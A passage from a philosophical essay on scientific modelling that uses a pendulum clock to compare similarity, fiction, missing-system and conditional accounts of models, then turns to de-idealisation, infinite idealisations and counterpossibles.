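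Michael Weisberg, who also explains models by similarity, replies that scientists interpret their mathematics. They let one number in the structure stand for a period, and in that sense the model has a period. This explains why physicists talk as they do, but the difficulty remains, because a number that stands for two seconds does not itself last two seconds.

Giere's supermarket example suggests a better reply. Suppose the plan is to be back in forty minutes. The plan specifies that time without itself taking forty minutes, and a forty-one-minute trip fits it fairly well. Similarly, one could say that the pendulum model specifies a period of 2.000 seconds and that the clock's period is within 0.5 per cent of that. The comparison then makes sense, and the owner can test it exactly as before.

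But this repair gives up the simplest version of Giere's idea. Two cars resemble each other because each has a top speed, but a specification has no period to share with a clock, so "resemblance" now only loosely means that the clock meets a description. Philosophers who want a model that really swings have to look for another kind of object, such as a fictional pendulum or a merely possible one.

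### The same clock in Suppe's terms

Suppe would say that the hall clock's pendulum would have a period of 2.000 seconds if its rod weighed nothing and nothing else interfered. To test this, the owner has to correct the measured 1.992 seconds for the rod's mass and any other influence large enough to matter. On Giere's account, the owner compares the uncorrected figure with the model's 2.000 seconds and checks whether the difference is within the tolerance.

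Usually both claims are true of a decent clock, but one can be true when the other is false. If somebody fits a brass rod that weighs half as much as the bob, the period falls to about 1.93 seconds, 3.4 per cent below the model's, and Giere's hypothesis is false. Suppe's claim is still true, because the period would have been 2.000 seconds with a massless rod.

The opposite can happen in an ornamental clock whose pendulum is 0.7 metres long. Swinging freely, the pendulum would have a period of about 1.68 seconds, but an electromagnet forces it to take 2.000. Its period matches that of the 0.994-metre model exactly, yet the corresponding claim in Suppe's style, that it would take 2.000 seconds without outside influences, is false. A hypothesis that the pendulum resembles the model in length as well as period would also be false.

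So Giere's kind of claim is more useful for deciding whether the clock is good enough as it stands. Suppe's is more useful for planning changes to the clock, because it separates the effects of gravity and length from everything else. But to use Suppe's, the owner needs to know what to correct for, while Giere's tolerance requires only a measurement and a decision about how much error is acceptable.

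### A clock that nobody has made

A model cannot be similar to a clock that does not exist. Toon raises this problem using the ether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. They built mechanical models that seem to represent the ether as being a certain way, but there is no ether for the models to be similar to. Frigg and Nguyen add that a scientist cannot hypothesise about the ether, or make a model stand for it, if it does not exist.

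Giere's formula has the same limitation, since it requires W to be part of the real world. Toon suggests reading Giere's account as covering only some cases of representation and leaving models without targets to another theory. In correspondence with Toon, Giere doubted that anyone could state necessary and sufficient conditions for modelling, and suggested treating his own account as an idealised model of what scientists do.

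An unbuilt clock is in a better position than the ether, because somebody may build it. Giere allowed for models that have nothing to apply to yet. He remarked that a planned shopping trip is a model of a trip even if an emergency prevents the trip from ever taking place. The plan can exist now, but nobody can yet say how well the trip fits it. A clockmaker with a set of drawings can likewise define a model today and calculate its period. The theoretical hypothesis has to become a forecast, which might read:

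> The workshop's first clock from these drawings, completed before the end of next year, will have a period within 0.5 per cent of 2.000 seconds. This is the period the owner measures by timing a hundred swings indoors in London, before anyone turns the nut under the bob.

Each part of this forecast rules out a way of avoiding a clear result. The drawings and the word "first" settle which clock counts without mentioning its period. If the forecaster had said only that "a proper seconds clock" would match the model, any clock that failed could be dismissed as not a proper one. The forecaster must also choose the period and the tolerance before anyone measures the clock. This is Downes's requirement again, and it is easier to break when the clock has not been built, because the forecaster has so much time to change their mind.

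The place matters because gravity is weaker near the equator. Where g is 9.78 m/s², each swing of the same pendulum takes about 0.15 per cent longer, and the clock loses more than two minutes a day. The nut matters even more, because a clockmaker who turns it until the period is exactly 2.000 seconds has made the clock resemble the model, so their later agreement is no evidence that the calculation was right.

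Without a deadline, the forecast could never fail, because there would always be more time to build the clock. But if a deadline is set and the workshop closes next month, the forecast fails and we learn nothing about pendulums. It is therefore better to make two forecasts, one about whether the workshop will finish the clock and one about how the clock will behave if it does. If the clock is never built, the second forecast remains untested, and it would be wrong to count it as a success just because nothing contradicted it.

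Until the deadline, the forecaster has to rely on clocks that already exist. Giere noted that one can extend a hypothesis about a single spring to a class of springs and test it by measuring a random sample. Nobody can draw a random sample from a class that includes clocks not yet made, so the workshop's earlier clocks are a guide to the next one only to the extent that its drawings follow their design.

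## Models as fictions and as possible objects

Giere's model pendulum is an abstract object, so it does not swing, though a pendulum in a novel might. Godfrey-Smith wrote in 2006 that modellers often take themselves to be describing imaginary populations or economies, and suggested that these might be the same sort of thing as Sherlock Holmes's London or Tolkien's Middle-earth. People can discuss these places and correct one another about them, even though neither exists.

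Godfrey-Smith later called this view of models, as imaginary things that would be physical if they were real, the "folk ontology" of modelling. He meant that modellers' habits imply this view of what they study, whether or not a philosopher could defend it. He also thought the analogy with fiction made comparing a model with the world less mysterious. Readers compared George Orwell's *Animal Farm* with Soviet Russia, for example, even though the story is about farm animals.

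The analogy is only a start, because philosophers also disagree about what fictional characters such as Sherlock Holmes are. In *Models and Fiction*, Frigg supports the proposal but warns that by itself it explains "the unclear by the obscure". He therefore borrows the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, which starts from children's games.

### Make-believe with rules

In an example of Walton's, children in a wood agree that tree stumps are bears. Walton calls the stumps props and the agreement a principle of generation, because it generates truths in the game. Wherever there is a stump, the children are to imagine a bear. If there is a stump behind a bush where nobody has looked, in the game there is a bear there. A child who mistakes a molehill for a stump may imagine a bear, but in the game there is no bear there. The players can therefore be ignorant or mistaken about what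 is true in their own game.

Frigg (2010), in *Fiction in Science*, treats the written description of a model as a prop. Scientists tend to open such descriptions with "consider" or "assume", which invites readers to imagine something rather than believe it. His definition of truth in a fiction, which he calls being fictional, comes to this:

> A claim is fictional in a work if and only if the work, together with its principles of generation, prescribes that people imagine it.

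For a model, the work is the description, and the principles include whatever laws the modellers take for granted.

Fibonacci's immortal rabbits are a good example. The usual version starts with one newborn pair. Each pair matures for a month and then produces a new pair at the end of every following month. The number of pairs in any month is therefore the sum of the numbers in the previous two months, which gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, up to 144 in the twelfth month. The description does not contain the number 144, but in the fiction there are 144 pairs that month, and this was so before anyone did the addition.

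Readers of novels do something similar with looser rules. In David Lodge's *Changing Places*, Morris Zapp, a professor of English, sets out to write commentaries on Jane Austen that will leave nothing for anyone else to say. Lodge doesn't need to say that Zapp is arrogant and will never finish, because readers can infer this from what they know about professors.

Even the rabbit model has some loose rules. If readers may assume that the rabbits weigh as much as real ones, say two kilograms each, then the rabbits outweigh the Earth before the end of the tenth year. It is unclear whether this is true in Fibonacci's model, and biologists do not need to decide, because they would stop using the model long before then. Frigg admits that the principles of generation are difficult to state and expects them to differ between disciplines. He also accepts that one description can produce two models,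 for instance when physicists apply classical mechanics to it and then quantum mechanics.

This account explains what makes a statement about a model true, and how anyone can check it, when the things the model describes do not exist. Fibonacci's rabbits do not exist, so "there are 144 pairs" is false taken by itself. But someone who says it about the model means that in the model there are 144 pairs, which is true, and they can check it by working through the description and the rules. Comparisons work in much the same way. A breeder who says that her rabbits multiply more slowly than Fibonacci's is comparing her rabbits' growth rate with the rate that readers of the model are to imagine, which does not require Fibonacci's rabbits to exist.

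### From the story to the world

The breeder learns nothing about her own rabbits from this. For that, Frigg also requires that the model denote its target and come with a key for turning facts about the model into claims about the target. He explains this with a map of North London. A yellow line 4.5 centimetres long joins Camden Road railway station to Kentish Town tube station. Yellow lines stand for main roads, and 4.55 centimetres on the map stand for a kilometre, so the user concludes that a main road about a kilometre long joins the two stations.

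Scientific models rarely come with an explicit key for translating what holds in the model into claims about the world. The simplest key would be that whatever holds in the model also holds in the world, but Frigg thinks that very few models work this way. If the rabbits in a breeding model never die, for example, this key implies that real rabbits live for ever. Another key applies to idealisations that push some property to an extreme, such as a surface without friction. Frigg adopts Laymon's condition that real systems behave more like the ideal one as they get closer to it. He adds that experimenters must be able, at least in principle, to keep bringing the real system closer to the ideal, for example by making a tabletop smoother and smoother.

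Toon and Arnon Levy have developed versions of make-believe in which modellers imagine things about the real system directly, without an imaginary system in between. On their approach, a physicist who treats the bob of the hall clock as a point mass is imagining something false about that bob, just as a child imagines something false about a stump. Godfrey-Smith agrees that some modelling is like this but thinks that much of biology is not. Biologists often describe one imaginary population exactly and then use bits of ecology and demography to relate it to many real populations, so there is no single real population that they are pretending about.

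### Candidates for the ideal pendulum

Thomson-Jones asked what the ideal pendulum is, if it is anything at all. In his paper on missing systems (long version 2007, published in *Synthese* in 2010), he considered several answers. Each makes sense of some of what physicists say about the pendulum but has drawbacks.

The model might be a mathematical structure, meaning a set of objects with relations among them. This would explain why calculation is such a good way to study the pendulum. But the structure leaves out part of what physicists describe. An electric circuit without resistance, made from a one-henry coil and a capacitor of 0.101 farads, oscillates with a period of two seconds. So does a pendulum 0.994 metres long when its swing is small, and equations of the same form govern both. If the model were only the structure, nothing would make it a model of a pendulum rather than of a circuit.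 Frigg makes a related point about three iron rods of different lengths and three books of different prices. Both sets have the same structure, three things in order, but anything with this structure must also have more concrete features, such as length or price.

One could put the physics back by treating the pendulum as a bundle of properties, such as having a rod of a certain length, having a rod with no mass, and swinging. A bundle is abstract and cannot swing, but it can contain the property of swinging, and a real clock can have many of the properties in it. On this view, physicists speak loosely when they say that the ideal pendulum swings. The view also has trouble with the period, which is not in the textbook's description and which students have to calculate. If the bundle contains only what is in the description, it leaves out the period. If it also contains everything that follows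 from the description, somebody has to say which laws to use, which is the same difficulty Frigg has with principles of generation.

Thomson-Jones also considers reading these descriptions as fictions to which no object corresponds. Frigg's account is of this kind, and he counts it as an advantage that his account does not commit anyone to the existence of fictional things. However, philosophers who accept this view can no longer say literally that a physicist studies the ideal pendulum and finds that it resembles a clock. They have to rephrase every such remark in terms of what people are supposed to imagine, and then show that the new version explains as much as the old one.

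The metaphysician Peter van Inwagen thinks that fictional characters exist as abstract objects that critics talk about. Sherlock Holmes has the property of being Conan Doyle's best-known character, but he only "holds" the property of being a detective, since no abstract object solves crimes. The ideal pendulum could likewise have the property of appearing in many textbooks and hold the property of swinging. Physicists would then have a single object to talk about without having to say that an abstract object moves. However, this view still needs an account of what it is to hold a property. A real pendulum clock has its period and the ideal pendulum only holds one, so they do not resemble each other in the way that two clocks do. Treating the pendulum as an abstract object also does not help anyone find out which properties it holds, just as readers learn from the stories, and not from the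 abstract object, that Holmes holds the property of living in Baker Street.

Only one of these candidates, a pendulum in another possible world, would really swing. David Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real and concrete as ours, though cut off from it in space and time. If he was right, some of them contain pendulums with massless rods, and those pendulums have lengths and periods in the same sense that pendulums in clocks do. Few philosophers have accepted so many universes. The theory also doesn't help physicists calculate the period, because nobody can time a pendulum in another world and they still have to work it out from the description.

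There would also be too many pendulums, because the textbook does not specify the colour of the bob. Pendulums with red bobs and pendulums with blue ones fit its description equally well, and "the ideal pendulum" does not pick out any one of them. Godfrey-Smith allows that a large set of fully detailed possibilities can represent a sketchy story, but he points out that imagining does not usually feel like that. He compares models to deep-sea animals that are largely transparent, with a few visible parts scattered through them.

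### Descriptions that nothing could fit

Lewis's worlds contain everything that is possible, but some useful descriptions are inconsistent, and nothing possible fits those. Thomson-Jones takes an example from the philosopher of physics Mathias Frisch. In a synchrotron, magnets bend fast electrons round a ring, and the electrons give off radiation as they turn. Physicists can calculate this radiation in two steps. They first work out an electron's path from the magnetic force alone, which changes the electron's direction but not its speed, so the electron goes round in a circle without losing energy. They then use this path to calculate how much energy the electron radiates. Since energy is conserved, the electron must lose the energy it radiates, so the two steps together describe an electron that both keeps all its energy and loses some.

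An electron with an energy of 3 billion electronvolts on a circle of 10 metres radius radiates about 720,000 electronvolts per turn. This is less than 0.03 per cent of its energy, so physicists can safely ignore the loss when they calculate a single turn. But no possible electron does both things, however small the loss. Frigg gives an example from thermodynamics, where physicists make correct predictions using infinitely slow transformations. He notes that the idea contradicts itself, because an infinitely slow change is no change at all.

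An inconsistent model also can't be a single mathematical structure, since no structure satisfies equations that contradict each other. A bundle of properties can contain incompatible ones, and a fictional character can hold them, as when a novelist mistakenly gives a hero two birthdays. The make-believe account can handle inconsistency if it limits which inferences readers may draw. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a reader who applied it to the synchrotron model would have to imagine every claim about the electron, however absurd. Physicists avoid this by using each assumption only in its own step of the calculation, and the model's principles of generation have to include that restriction.

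### Can philosophers of science leave it to metaphysicians?

Metaphysicians have to explain fictional characters such as Sherlock Holmes anyway, so philosophers of science might hope to leave the ideal pendulum to them as well. Frigg comes close to saying so when he writes that there may be good reasons to believe in fictional objects, but that the needs of science are not among them.

Thomson-Jones thinks philosophers of science cannot leave the matter there, because their own explanations rely on missing systems. One such explanation is that people learn about clocks from the ideal pendulum because clocks resemble it. This works as it stands if the pendulum is one of Lewis's, but it needs rewording if the pendulum is a bundle of properties or a fictional character. If the pendulum is a bare structure, an electric circuit resembles it just as well as a clock does. A metaphysician could therefore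 settle what the pendulum is in a way that left the philosopher of science without an explanation.

Frigg seems right about scientists, since Lima and Arun could time their lead cylinder without any opinion about fictional objects, but not about philosophers who explain the scientists' success by resemblance to such an object. Thomson-Jones returned to the subject about a decade later in *Realism about Missing Systems* (2019). A realist about missing systems, in the usual sense, thinks that things like the ideal pendulum really exist. The realist still has to choose whether they are structures, bundles, characters or possible objects, and then deal with the problems of that choice.

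### Objections to the word "fiction"

Giere told Frigg that he had not meant his abstract objects to be fictions, and in 2009 he argued in print against regarding scientific models as works of fiction. One of his reasons, as Weinert (2016) reports in *Hypothetical, not Fictional Worlds*, is that people can fairly criticise a model, but not a novel, for failing to represent something.

Weinert prefers to say that models describe hypothetical worlds. A modeller describes the real world as if it contained only the parts included in the model, and can later put back some of what is missing. Astronomers who began with circular orbits can replace them with ellipses and add the moons. Nobody could correct Thornton Wilder's play *Our Town* in this way, because Wilder invented the town. Weinert adds that modellers work under constraints such as measured constants, known laws and the need for consistency,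 while the makers of the film *Avatar* were free to make mountains float.

These differences are real, but they weaken Frigg's view less than Weinert supposes. Frigg counts a text as fiction if its function is to get people to imagine things, so a novel can be accurate and a news report doesn't become fiction by being false. He can treat the known laws as principles of generation, and describe de-idealisation as changing what people are to imagine so that it suits the target better. The remaining disagreement is partly about what to call fiction.

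Weinert's own distinction between the hypothetical and the purely fictional is also hard to draw. He counts Maxwell's demon as hypothetical. The demon is an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, heating one side of a box and cooling the other without using any energy. Weinert writes that it does not violate the laws of physical possibility, but also that it must fail because it is itself subject to the second law of thermodynamics.

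Still, "hypothetical" is a better word than "fictional" outside philosophy. If an engineer tells a minister that the safety case for a new reactor rests on a fiction, the minister will think it was fabricated.

### Machines that do not exist yet

Most of this debate makes no difference to a forecast. Suppose the workshop has drawings for a clock but has not built it, and five philosophers, one for each candidate, agree that the model's period is 2.000 seconds. One thinks that the figure belongs to a structure, and another that it belongs to a pendulum in a world of its own. To explain why the finished clock should come within 0.5 per cent of this figure, all five will cite tests of Newtonian mechanics, the weight of the rod and the workshop's earlier clocks. If one of them switches from Lewis's view to van Inwagen's, that is no reason to widen the tolerance.

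Lewis's view could even mislead a forecaster into treating a possible machine as a likely one. If a machine is possible, then on his view there is a world in which it works. But there are also worlds in which it fails, and nobody can observe a sample of them to estimate how often that happens.

The choice of view does affect whether the model represents anything before the clock exists. Frigg requires a model to denote its target, so an unbuilt clock seems to raise the same problem as the ether. However, he uses "exist" in a timeless sense in which Aristotle and the Byzantine Empire both exist, and in that sense a clock that somebody finishes next year exists too. The model may then represent it already. If nobody ever finishes the clock, the model never represented one, even though the drawings are the same. Make-believe about the target itself has a more immediate problem, since there is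 no bob yet to pretend about. The forecast doesn't depend on settling these questions, since it concerns only how the clock will behave if the workshop finishes it.

If a clock's drawings contradict each other, no clock can fit them. But a contradiction in a model does not show that the machine is impossible, since engineers have built many synchrotrons whose models contain contradictions. A critic who finds a contradiction in the model of a planned machine needs to find out whether it comes from the design or only from the simplifications, and how large an error it causes.

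Frigg's account also points to a risk in describing a new machine in words alone. Lodge's readers fill in Zapp's character from what they know about professors, and they mostly agree. For the clock, readers can use mechanics to fill in what the drawings leave out. Without equations, readers have to fill the gaps from machines they already know, and two readers may do this differently without noticing. They will then disagree about what is true in the model before either makes a claim about the real machine. If they write down the principles they are using, they can at least find out where they disagree.

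## Models as conditional statements

It is hard to say what kind of object the textbook pendulum is, but a physicist can state how it behaves without treating it as an object. If a bob on a massless one-metre rod swung gently in a vacuum, it would take 2.01 seconds to swing there and back. On this reading, a model is a conditional statement. The if-clause, or antecedent, describes the system, and the consequent gives the calculated behaviour.

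Godfrey-Smith defended this reading in 2020. He still holds that modellers think of themselves as studying imaginary systems, and admits he has done so himself when building models. But he argues that an outsider who wants to explain why modelling works need not agree with them. He finds a precedent in the philosophy of mathematics. Mathematicians talk about numbers as objects, but philosophers known as nominalist structuralists deny that such objects exist. They read a theorem about the real numbers as the claim that any concrete system that satisfies certain basic principles also satisfies the theorem. Similarly, a claim about the ideal pendulum can be read as a claim about anything that had its features.

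In his paper on missing systems, Thomson-Jones argues that treating models as conditionals may suit Suppe's view but not Giere's, because Giere requires models to resemble real systems, and a system such as a clock cannot resemble an if-then sentence.

The antecedent may or may not mention a particular target. A biologist may begin "If the Adriatic Sea contained just two species of fish", which is close to Toon's and Levy's idea of imagining something false about a real system. Or the biologist may begin "If there were a sea like this" and decide later which seas to compare with it.

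### What makes the conditional true

Modellers need a stricter conditional than the material conditional, the simplest one in logic, which is true whenever its antecedent is false. Since no rod is massless, the statement "if a pendulum has a massless rod, its period is three seconds" would be true as a material conditional, and so would the same statement with any other period.

A counterfactual says what would be true if something false were true. Most philosophers start from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which Dohrn calls the orthodoxy in *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*. On this account, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the closest possible worlds where its antecedent holds, meaning those that differ least from the actual world. Lewis thought possible worlds were real places, but the account works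 just as well if they are only ways things might have gone.

To decide whether a dry match in a kitchen drawer would have lit if someone had struck it at noon, we consider possible worlds (ways things could have gone) in which someone strikes it and as little else as possible is different. In these worlds the match is still dry and the kitchen still has air, so the match lights. We ignore worlds in which the kitchen floods that morning, because they differ from ours more than they need to.

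On this account, anything the antecedent doesn't mention stays as it actually is. "If someone had dropped the milk bottle from 20 metres, it would have landed at 19.8 metres per second" is false because the closest world in which someone drops the bottle still has air, and the bottle lands there at 17.8 metres per second. The sentence becomes true only when the speaker adds "in a vacuum". A modeller who writes out a model as a conditional has to include every such assumption in the antecedent, even those that textbooks leave unstated, so writing the conditional is a good way to find them.

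Such sentences may never be strictly true. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that most counterfactuals are false. A struck match might fail to light because of some very improbable accident in its chemistry, and if it might not light, it is wrong to say that it would. The problem remains even when the result is calculated. Godfrey-Smith points out that 7 + 5 = 12 is a necessary truth, but someone who puts seven marbles on a table and then five more will have twelve there only if none rolls off. He is willing to follow John Mackie, who thought that people assess counterfactuals by imagining a set-up and running it forward under the laws they accept. On this view, some results are better than others, but none is determinately true or false. The difference hardly matters for the pendulum, because a physicist can rely on a good counterfactual much as they would on a true one.

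### From the conditional to a real clock

A conditional about a massless rod is not yet about any clock. Godfrey-Smith gets from one to the other by way of approximation, and the core of his argument has three steps:

1. If a system had exactly these features, it would behave in exactly this way.
2. The real system nearly has these features.
3. A system that nearly has these features behaves in nearly this way.

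If all three steps hold, the real system behaves nearly as the modeller calculated. For the clock in the hall, the first step gives a period of 2.000 seconds for a massless rod 0.994 metres long. The owner supports the second by measuring and weighing the rod. The third does not follow from the other two, as Godfrey-Smith acknowledges. For example, a credit card number with one wrong digit is nearly right, but the payment still fails.

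For the length of the pendulum, the third step follows from mathematics. The period varies with the square root of the length, so an error of 1 per cent in the length causes an error of only about half a per cent in the period. But the third step can hold for one consequence of a model and fail for another, as the car jump over Tower Bridge shows. If the bridge's leaves stand at 21 degrees instead of 20, the lowest safe speed rises only slightly, from about 7.4 to 7.6 metres per second, but a driver who crosses at exactly 7.4 fails to make the jump.

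Modellers can also support the third step with robustness analysis, in which they build several models that simplify the target in different ways and check whether all of them give roughly the same result. If they do, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification, and the real system may well show it too. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share an assumption. A physicist could vary the rod, the air and the width of the swing, get a period close to two seconds each time, and never notice that every model assumed a fixed pivot.

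### Putting the rod's mass back

De-idealisation tests the third step more directly. *Galilean Idealization* (McMullin 1985) describes the practice of simplifying a problem to make it tractable, in the expectation that scientists can later put back what they left out. McMullin called this Galilean idealisation after Galileo, who used how bodies fall as resistance decreases to infer how they would fall with none.

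The rod of the hall clock is easy to put back. Let μ be the mass of a uniform rod divided by the mass of the bob. The period is then

T = 2π√(L/g) × √( (1 + μ/3) / (1 + μ/2) )

With L at 0.994 metres, the pendulum's period is 1.932 seconds if the rod has half the bob's mass, 1.984 if it has a tenth, 1.998 if it has a hundredth, and 2.000 if it has no mass. For light rods, the fractional error from ignoring the rod's mass is about μ/12, where μ is the rod's mass divided by the bob's, so halving the rod's mass halves the error. The third step requires the error to shrink in this way as the rod gets lighter, and we can also use the formula to calculate how light the rod must be for a given accuracy.

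The formula comes from the same mechanics as the original model, so it could share that model's faults. A stronger test compares the correction with a measurement. In 1913 Niels Bohr published a model of the hydrogen atom in which an electron circles a stationary, infinitely heavy nucleus. For helium atoms that have lost one electron, the model gives spectral lines at exactly four times the frequency of the corresponding hydrogen lines. The astronomer Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr then let the nuclei move in his model, and the calculated ratio rose to 4.0016 because a helium nucleus is about four times as heavy as a hydrogen nucleus and moves less.

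But Bohr's model was badly wrong about the electron's angular momentum. In the atom's lowest energy state it gives a value of ħ (Planck's constant divided by 2π), which experiments contradict. Adding detail about the orbits could not fix this, and physicists had to replace the orbits with quantum mechanics. McMullin thought that a model which had guided research so well for fifteen years must have had "a 'fit' of some sort" with the atom. That seems right, as long as nobody treats the model's success with the spectral lines as evidence about the angular momentum.

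Putting details back is often harder than this. Knuuttila and Morgan, in *Deidealization*, treat the prospect of de-idealisation as an influential defence of idealised models, but question how easily scientists can do it. Economists find it difficult, though they try all the time because policymakers and citizens expect answers about actual economies. One reason may be that an economist who drops the assumption that buyers know everything has to choose among a great many possibilities for what they do know, whereas the rod has a single mass that anyone can find with a scale.

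### The wet match

De-idealisation adds conditions to the antecedent of a conditional, which can make a true conditional false. For example, the match in the drawer would light if someone struck it, but not if they soaked it first.

Both statements are true, and the closest-world account explains why they do not conflict. The match is actually dry, so in the closest worlds where someone strikes it, it is dry and lights. The worlds where someone soaks it first are further away, and in the closest of those it does not light. If the match also had a waterproof coating, it would light even after being soaked. By contrast, a law such as "all struck matches light" would, if true, cover wet matches too.

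If several corrections to a model change its predictions little, that is only weak evidence that a different kind of correction will also change them little. For example, a rigid pendulum 20 centimetres long, balanced upside down, falls at the slightest touch. Allowing for the air and the weight of the rod doesn't change this prediction. But if a motor shakes the pivot up and down by a centimetre each way, more than about 32 times a second, the pendulum stays upright and returns to that position when pushed. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained the effect in 1951.

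Partial corrections can also make a good prediction worse. Suppose a clock pendulum's rod weighs a twentieth as much as its bob, which shortens the period by 0.4 per cent, and the pendulum swings nearly 15 degrees to each side, which lengthens it by the same amount. The simple formula ignores both effects but gives the right answer because the two errors cancel. A physicist who corrects only for the rod's mass will predict a period that is too short, and may wrongly conclude that the mass was better left out.

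### Ever longer ellipsoids

Near-satisfaction can also fail when the antecedent describes a limit, such as an infinitely long object or an infinite number of particles. In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2011) shows how this happens by distinguishing approximation, which describes the target inexactly, from idealisation, which introduces a second system to represent the target.

He begins with a body falling through a medium that resists weakly, in proportion to the body's speed. If k measures the resistance, the speed after time t is

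v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) ≈ gt

where the last part holds for short times. With k at 0.1 per second, the true speed after one second is 9.3 metres per second, while gt gives 9.8. Here it is safe to go from the approximation to an idealisation, because a body falling in a vacuum would have a speed of exactly gt.

It is not always safe to assume that a good approximation describes some ideal system exactly. For example, bacteria that keep dividing grow in number roughly as e^(kt). The formula is never exact, because it gives fractions of a bacterium, but the fractional error shrinks as the colony grows. There is still no ideal colony that the formula describes exactly, because for an infinite colony it reduces to "infinity equals infinity".

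Norton's clearest cases come from geometry. He enlarges a sphere of radius 1 in one of three ways and tracks the ratio of its surface area to its volume. The first way stretches the sphere into a capsule, a cylinder of length a with rounded ends. The second expands it evenly into a sphere of radius a. The third stretches it along one axis into an ellipsoid that extends a distance a on either side of its centre and keeps a radius of 1 at its middle.

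| a | Capsule | Sphere | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.12 | 0.30 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 0.03 | 2.36 |
| Limit of the ratios | 2 | 0 | 3π/4 ≈ 2.36 |
| Ratio for the infinite shape | 2 (cylinder) | no such shape | 2 (cylinder) |

The capsules approach an infinite cylinder, and their ratios approach 2, which is also the cylinder's ratio. The spheres' ratios approach zero, but there is no infinite sphere to have a ratio of zero, because every point in space is a finite distance from the centre.

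The ellipsoids are the most misleading. As an ellipsoid grows longer, any fixed stretch around its middle looks more like part of a cylinder, and the limit is an infinite cylinder. But a finite ellipsoid tapers along its whole length, so a large part of it is always noticeably thinner than the cylinder, and thinner objects have more surface for their volume. Its surface area approaches π²a and its volume is 4πa/3, so the ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4. Using the cylinder to estimate this ratio for a very long ellipsoid would give an answer about 15 per cent too low, and choosing a longer ellipsoid would not reduce the error.

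In terms of the three steps, it is true that an infinitely long ellipsoid of this kind would have a ratio of 2, and a very long one seems nearly to satisfy that antecedent, but its ratio does not approach 2 as it gets longer. To avoid the mistake, one has to calculate the ratio for ellipsoids of finite length and find its limit as the length increases, instead of calculating the ratio for the infinite shape and assuming that long ones must be close to it.

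Physicists run this risk in the theory of boiling and similar changes. Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, in *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, use the example of a kettle, which holds a finite number of particles, although physicists often treat boiling as if the number were infinite. Norton shows that in an endless chain of weights joined by springs, all at rest, the weights can start to move with no cause and no source of energy, although every finite chain conserves energy. Physicists who work with infinite systems exclude such behaviour by adding conditions chosen to match what finite systems do. Norton concludes that the theory of boiling needs only the trend in large finite systems, and that assuming an infinite kettle adds risk but no knowledge.

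### Antecedents that nothing could satisfy

The closest-world account has trouble with models whose antecedents are impossible. If the antecedent holds in no possible world, then there is no world where it holds and the consequent fails, so the conditional counts as true whatever its consequent is. Philosophers call such conditionals counterpossibles and say they are vacuously true.

Breaking a law of physics does not by itself make an antecedent impossible in this sense, because the laws might have been different, and perhaps there could have been massless rods. But no possible system fits the inconsistent synchrotron model, and many philosophers think that other models are in the same position. The logistic equation, for example, describes a population that grows quickly at first and then levels off at the largest number its habitat can support. It treats the number of rabbits as a continuous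 quantity, but rabbits come in whole numbers. If such a population is impossible, then on the standard account it is true both that it would level off and that it would die out, so the first of the three steps would take no effort and establish nothing useful.

Some philosophers respond by changing the account. Berto, French and colleagues defend the common-sense view that some counterpossibles (conditionals with impossible antecedents) are false, while Timothy Williamson holds that all of them are true. Matthew McLoone proposes adding impossible worlds and ranking them by closeness, as possible worlds are ranked. A world where rabbits are continuous and the population levels off breaks only the rule that rabbits are discrete. If the population obeyed the equation but died out, the world would also break the rules of mathematics, so it would be further away and would not affect whether the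 conditional is true.

Biologists seem to agree with McLoone about the rabbits. *Counterpossibles in science* describes an experiment in which 86 biologists assessed two conditionals of this kind about a well-known biological model. They consistently judged one true and the other false, and said they had relied on what follows mathematically. This is good evidence about how biologists reason, but Dohrn offers several ways to accept it and still keep the standard account.

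One is to say that people judge a conditional by looking for an argument from the antecedent to the consequent, without asking whether the antecedent is possible. Dohrn uses this to answer Matthias Jenny's example from computer science. No algorithm can decide for every formula of standard logic whether it is valid, or for every program whether it will eventually stop. Theorists still say that if there were an algorithm for the first problem, there would be one for the second, but they deny that there would also be one for the truths of arithmetic. Dohrn replies that they are relying on the fact that a procedure exists for turning answers about validity into answers about programs, but none exists for turning them into answers about arithmetic, which is so even if both conditionals are vacuously true.

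In other cases Dohrn replaces the impossible antecedent with a possible one. Peter Tan suggests that diamond conducts electricity poorly because it would have conducted better without its covalent bonds, but a thing without those bonds would not be diamond. Dohrn therefore applies the conditional to the matter that makes up the diamond, which could lose the bonds and become something else. For the rabbits, he would drop the conditional and say that the equation implies that the population levels off, not that it dies out. He also notes that Godfrey-Smith's wording, "if a pair of populations had features F", avoids the problem because the populations need not be rabbits.

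Dohrn's replies seem to give modellers everything they need in practice, but also to weaken the conditional reading. "Levelling off follows from the equation" is a statement about mathematics and no longer describes how any rabbits would behave. Only the second and third steps connect the model with rabbits, though they can often do so adequately. In a population of 10,000, rounding to the nearest whole rabbit changes the number by at most 0.005 per cent, so treating the population as continuous is harmless. In a population of ten, the same rounding can change the number by 5 per cent, and a bad winter can kill them all. The population in the equation never reaches zero, so the equation is unsuitable for predicting whether ten rabbits will survive.

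### Conditionals about things people may yet build

"If the rod had no mass, the period would be 2.000 seconds" is contrary to fact, and no clockmaker can make its antecedent true. "If the workshop builds the clock in these drawings, its period will be within 0.5 per cent of 2.000 seconds" is open. The speaker does not know whether the antecedent is true, and the workshop can make it true. Godfrey-Smith suggests that conditional thinking began with cases like this, in which someone planning an action works out what will happen if they take it.

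A forecast about an unbuilt clock usually combines the two. The forecaster supposes that the workshop will build the clock, which it may, and then calculates as though its rod had no mass, which will be false whatever the workshop does. The owner of the hall clock can weigh its rod, but nobody can weigh the new clock's rod yet. The second of the three steps, the claim that the new clock will nearly fit the model, is therefore also a forecast and can turn out wrong.

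People also assess open conditionals differently from counterfactual ones. The standard example is a pair of sentences about President Kennedy's death. Anyone who knows that somebody shot him will accept "If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did". Only a person who believes in a second gunman or a wider plot will accept "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have". To assess the first sentence, we keep what we know about the shooting and suppose we were wrong about who did it. To assess the second, we suppose that events went differently and work out the consequences.

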